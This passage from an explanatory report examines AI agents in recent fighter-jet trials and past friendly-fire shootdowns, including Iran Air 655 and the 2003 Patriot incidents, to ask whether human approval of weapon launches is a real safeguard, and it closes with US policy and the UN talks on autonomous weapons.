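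Flight tests are more realistic but much rarer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* dates them to April 2026. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas such aircraft had typically relied on simulated inputs, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. This step was important because real sensor data are noisy and incomplete. Even if the agent never failed in 27 attempts, its true failure rate could be about 10 per cent.

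Retraining also creates a new policy, which may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well, as a rule base may after a rule is added. Engineers can now repeat a large set of simulated tests after each change, but they still have to think of the situations that matter. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA manager responsible for the converted F-16s, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

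### Advice by radio

Some newer software gives the pilot information he would otherwise get from a person on the ground. In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested Starsage, made by the firm Raft, with pilots flying F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. An air battle manager normally watches the sensor feeds and directs several pilots. Raft designed Starsage to give each pilot his own agent.

Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*, which reprints a Fox News report, describes two messages from Starsage. When the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When they later asked for a threat assessment, it reported a single group of five enemy aircraft. Neither message was an order to attack, though the account describes the pilots as taking direction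 from an AI.

A human battle manager monitored every scenario, and the pilots could ask to speak to a person. Shubhi Mishra, chief executive of the system's developer, Raft, said people should always be involved in life-or-death decisions. She also said the system cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, but the account gives no measurements.

The sensor feed was simulated, so the test could not show whether Starsage would have recognised five real aircraft correctly. This matters because a pilot usually treats a report of five enemy aircraft as a fact, rather than as something to accept or reject like a recommended plan. If one of the five is friendly and he approves a missile launch against it, he will have based his consent on an error he had no part in making.

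### Who fired Centaur's missiles?

Centaur, Helsing's air combat agent, flew Saab's Gripen E fighter over the Baltic in three test flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The pilot switched Centaur on, and it manoeuvred the aircraft by itself in fights beyond visual range. In the third flight it flew against a crewed Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from outside command systems.

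The missiles were simulated, and the pilot decided whether to fire them. Saab (2025) said Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", and AIN (2025) also describes a cue at the point where the pilot would have fired. Helsing (2025) wrote that the agent "gave fire commands to the pilot", which sounds more like an order but describes the same tests. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is about level 4 for the weapon, because the computer selected the action and the pilot could choose whether to carry it out. The manoeuvring was closer to level 7. Helsing said a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

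This restriction may have been a choice about how to run the tests. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists the mission plan, rules of engagement and sensor data among Centaur's inputs, and manoeuvring and missile delivery among its outputs. A system that can already produce a firing decision might need only permission to carry it out.

The pilot's decision also comes late. A COMTAC user would have flown the approach himself, but Centaur flies it and then cues the pilot to fire. Suppose the cue comes 35 kilometres from an enemy who can fire at 30, and the two aircraft are closing at 600 metres a second. The pilot has about eight seconds to decide before the enemy can fire at him. The invented example in the earlier section allowed 25 seconds for a useful check, and a turn away took about 20. The pilot can refuse to fire, but Centaur has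 already flown him into a position where refusing may be dangerous.

Saab would probably reply that the pilot can do his checking earlier. In TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), Johan Segertoft, who heads the Gripen business, says that the agent frees the pilot's "brain power" for other things and that the pilot remains the commander. A pilot who uses the time to confirm who the other aircraft belongs to may make a better decision than one who is also flying, but he loses that advantage if he spends the time watching the agent or stops paying attention. A count of the bad firing cues that pilots refused would help show which happens, but the published accounts of the flights don't include one.

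By November 2026 Saab had also flown its own AI agents in the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) and Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* both report that the agents controlled the aircraft, but neither says who authorised any simulated shots. Saab intends the agents either to support a pilot or to fly an uncrewed aircraft beside him. It expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Peter Nilsson, who leads Saab's advanced programmes, was more cautious in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, saying that the harder question was how to turn successful flights into a dependable capability.

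### Ordering another aircraft to act

In October 2026 the US Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A jet from the air. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the YFQ-44A's software worked out how to follow them, including in simulated combat tasks. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reports that F-22s will be the first aircraft from which the Air Force directs these drones. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready uncrewed aircraft by 2032.

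Here the pilot speaks first, much as in Emerson and Reising's example of the railway bridge. How much he has decided depends on the order he gives. If he says "Fire at that aircraft", he has chosen the target, but "Clear the area ahead" might leave the software to decide which aircraft are enemies, which to attack and when.

Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed the simulated combat tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the F-22 pilot approved individual shots, or whether the software took any. According to the article, the pilot remained responsible for "higher-level tactical decisions", which may or may not include choosing a target.

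Udinmwen (2026) reported in July, in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*, that an uncrewed American fighter had fired a real AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A person elsewhere may have selected the target and given permission, so the launch alone does not show that software made the decision.

### Descent and resemblance

These systems look like a single line of development from the 1980s, but the documented links are fewer than the similarities.

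| System | What the pilot decided | What the machine did unasked | Link to the 1980s projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | Whether to follow suggested plans | Rearranged displays | Documented descent from the Pilot's Associate |
| CAMA | Whether to accept, change or reject a route | Warned of errors and adapted its plan | Shared idea of an electronic crewmember |
| X-62A and converted F-16s | When to hand over or take back control | Flew the aircraft | Same agency, different method |
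| Starsage | What to do with the information | Checked the number of aircraft against orders | Resemblance |
| Centaur | Whether to hand over control, and whether to fire | Flew the aircraft and cued the shot | Resemblance |
| YFQ-44A | What broad orders to give | Chose how to carry them out | Resemblance, with the roles reversed |

AlphaMosaic is battle management software that Leidos developed within ACE and has demonstrated on the F-15EX fighter. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) calls it a close parallel to the Pilot's Associate, because its agents coordinate much as the earlier program's five expert systems were meant to. But the techniques behind the agents are not public, and a similar design does not show that Leidos used the earlier work. The comparison is still a useful warning, because learned agents could contradict one another as the expert systems did.

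## Has human approval prevented wrongful decisions to fire?

None of the cockpit projects of the 1980s left a record of real decisions to fire, so the evidence about human approval has to come from other weapons. The best documented are the air defences of an American warship in 1988 and American Patriot missile batteries in 2003. In both cases people authorised the launches, which killed 293 people aboard an airliner and two allied aircraft.

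These cases show how approval can fail, but not how often it does. Inquiries usually follow disasters, and few people investigate a crew's decision not to fire on an aircraft.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

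The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers, displays and missiles, left more of the judgment to people than the cockpit expert systems were meant to. It tracked the aircraft's course, speed and height, but it could not identify the type of aircraft and did not recommend an attack. An officer made that recommendation. The captain, Will Rogers, also had a team to help him, unlike the pilot of a single-seat fighter.

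| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | One operator reports a military transponder code, and another tags the aircraft "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The crew tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
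| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Crew members report a descent, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |

The tapes contradict the crew about both the code and the descent. The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers radar interrogations with a code, used only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. The identification supervisor also saw a code in the military Mode II that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. It could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. His equipment received replies from a distance he chose, which did not update as the selected aircraft moved. He left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield to the ship.

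The airliner climbed the whole way, yet a petty officer repeatedly reported falling altitudes over the ship's internal circuit. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone under stress expects an attack and unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Other crew members also reported a descent, but they may have got the idea from him.

The crew could have caught this mistake in seconds. Captain Rogers's main air-defence adviser had a small readout in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it. He testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers did not normally use his own readout, and the large screens he watched could not show height.

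Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell to the floor. When an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

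Senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered neither error critical, because an attacker could use a civilian code and attack from the airliner's true height. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports Crowe's statement that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

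Crowe's defence of Rogers points to a problem that arose before anyone mentioned an F-14. The crew had already labelled the aircraft an assumed enemy, so Rogers was looking for a reason not to fire. Human approval is a weak safeguard when uncertainty counts in favour of shooting. Crist moved to correct the guidance under which crews gave this label to every aircraft coming from Iran.

Rogers's adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because nobody had detected signals from a fighter's radar. His waiting gives some support to Fogarty's view that better information might have stopped him, although he fired when the aircraft was ten miles closer, still without those signals.

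The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew judged that the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight. But he also considered the lack of radar signals and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and Rogers could have given those facts more weight.

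### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, came closer to giving its operators advice they could accept or reject. Its computers classified what the radar detected. MIT Technology Review describes how the operators saw these classifications as icons on a screen. They then had to decide whether to fire, and unlike a pilot, they could not gain time by turning away.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators believed they were under attack and launched a missile, which killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's finding that the computer's criteria were very broad because engineers had based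 them on many different anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

The operators checked the computer's classification by sending the aircraft a signal that friendly transponders answer automatically, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, probably a loss of power. The battery could not try the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have the codes. The computer had already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the operators' check repeated a test that had helped produce the classification.

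The operators had little information besides the computer's classification. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

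According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and destruction. That probably includes the missile's flight and some time before the operators faced the decision. If the operators could have used more of that time, better training might have helped them more than the one-minute figure suggests.

The American and British accounts emphasise different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the operators had followed their rules. The British board also criticised those rules, the operators' training and the aircraft's route home. The British government told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The British account is more useful, because transponders will sometimes fail and a sound procedure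 has to allow for that.

On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. The official summary did not explain why the units mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

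More people took part in this decision than in the Tornado case, but their checks were not independent. The second person used the same kind of radar as the first and had already heard the first person's answer, so the second opinion was worth much less.

### More than four thousand friends for every enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles. It also found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

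If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would produce about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the missile tracks would be friendly aircraft, even though the software identified friendly aircraft correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. An operator who knew only the 99.99 per cent figure would trust a missile icon far too much.

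Of the 11 engagements, nine were against missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were the shootdowns of aircraft. The batteries must have correctly left almost all friendly aircraft alone, but an operator deciding whether to fire needed to know how often the targets on the screen were real.

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the transponder system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more information between air defences and giving operators more control. More control would achieve little until operators were trained to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in following aircraft "have atrophied".

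Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people stopped other launches. The AI Incident Database reproduces the account of a journalist named Riggs, who recalled being in a Patriot command post when a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs also said that the screens sometimes showed missiles that did not exist. No official finding confirms that this warning saved an aircraft, but an accident inquiry would miss this sort of success.

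### Machine, crew and procedure

| Case | Machine | Crew | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Tracked the aircraft correctly, but left height off the large screens and did not keep the code reader on the aircraft | Linked a stray code to the airliner, reported a false descent and did not check it | Treated an unidentified aircraft from Iran as an enemy, and gave the air-defence adviser too many jobs |
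| Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile under very broad criteria; the Tornado's transponder also failed | Accepted the classification, as they had learned to do | Encouraged early firing, left out a set of codes and sent the aircraft home past the battery |
| F/A-18 | Contribution not made public | Treated each other's reports as confirmation | Provided no independent source of information |

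The crew of the Vincennes overrode correct data from the computer, while the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. Simply telling operators to trust machines more, or less, would therefore be a mistake. They need some way to tell whether the computer is right in a given case, such as a display that shows the evidence behind a classification.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also used Aegis, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Thirty-six years of experience with the system had not removed the danger of such mistakes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic.

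### Machine-generated targets in recent wars

Software now also helps armies find targets on the ground. Unlike a pilot responding to a cockpit recommendation, the person approving the attack is often in no immediate danger and may have hours to decide.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation into Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

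The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides agree that such software existed and that a person approved the attacks, but disagree about what the approval involved. The testimony is detailed and hard to explain as a misunderstanding of a database, but outsiders cannot check it without records of how long officers spent reviewing targets and how many they rejected.

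If the officers' figures are right, the army was not short of time in the way that Rogers was. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 3,100 hours, or roughly four working weeks for a staff of 20. Five minutes might still be far too little for a decision to kill someone, but spending only 20 seconds would have been a choice about staffing and pace.

The United States has also used such software. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East and that a person checked every step involving artificial intelligence. She said Central Command had also tried a program that recommended weapons and plans of attack, much as the cockpit projects had, but that it often did worse than people. Her account shows that human checks were official practice,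 but she did not say how many errors they caught.

### Safeguard or formality?

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can notice things that nobody programmed into the machine. The captain of the Sides did this when he considered what an F-14 could do to a ship, and Rogers did it briefly when he waited at 20 miles. A person can also refuse an order or recommendation that seems wrong, even if they can't prove it.

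Critics reply that people may be unable to use these powers in practice. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had a minute to decide, knew little about the aircraft and believed that a mistake would cost them their lives. Almost anyone would approve firing under those conditions. The experiments with airline pilots suggest that people can accept bad advice even when they have plenty of time, so allowing more time would not be enough on its own.

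The best answer to the critics is that designers and commanders can change these conditions by putting height on the main screen, supplying the missing codes and letting a crew wait without punishment. This is persuasive for attacks planned in advance, but less so for defence against a missile, where the enemy causes the shortage of time.

Approval is also supposed to keep somebody responsible, but the aftermath of these cases gives that argument only limited support. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18, and found that those who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. Leniency may have been fair to people who did what they were trained to do. But if following the machine and the rules is a complete defence, the person who approves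 a launch bears little responsibility for it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns that a person can take the blame for a system he barely controlled. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. It would be better to hold the operator responsible for what he could reasonably have checked, and the designers and commanders responsible for the criteria, the training and the time he had. In the Tornado's case, most of the blame would then fall on designers and commanders who were far from the battery.

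Some people, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that machines could make wrongful attacks rarer. Arkin has pointed out that a machine need not fear for its life or distort evidence to fit what it expects, and he used the Vincennes as an example. The tapes partly support him, because the computer had the correct altitude throughout. A program that warned that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 people.

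But the Tornado was shot down because a computer, which feels no fear, applied bad criteria. Arkin's argument is stronger for a machine that objects to an attack than for one that proposes it. Even accurate targeting software could increase the number of wrongful attacks. If it halved the share of attacks that were mistakes but led an army to attack three times as many targets, the number of mistakes would rise by half.

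### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level depended on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement did not require manual control of each shot.

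The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which ones to attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

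A pilot who accepts a recommended target has therefore selected it. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and does not require the software to show the pilot alternatives or the strongest evidence against firing. Its requirements for realistic testing, suitable operator training and understandable controls are more relevant to the problems found in 2003. These rules might have exposed the Patriot's broad criteria, but an investigator could not have used them to judge whether one minute was enough time to decide.

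The 2023 text was still in use in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in published terms of an agreement with the Pentagon. It is departmental policy, so the Secretary of Defense can change it without legislation, although Congress has required the department to report any changes.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts was given until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to settle elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, which lets a few countries block a text, and both Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York, but its votes are not binding.

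The experts' draft from 2025 would require human judgement and control suited to the context, but it covers only weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Software that recommends a missile launch and waits for a pilot's consent would probably fall outside that description, however little time the pilot had. Software that fires unless the pilot objects is harder to classify, because governments could disagree about whether a person who had a chance to intervene but stayed silent had intervened.
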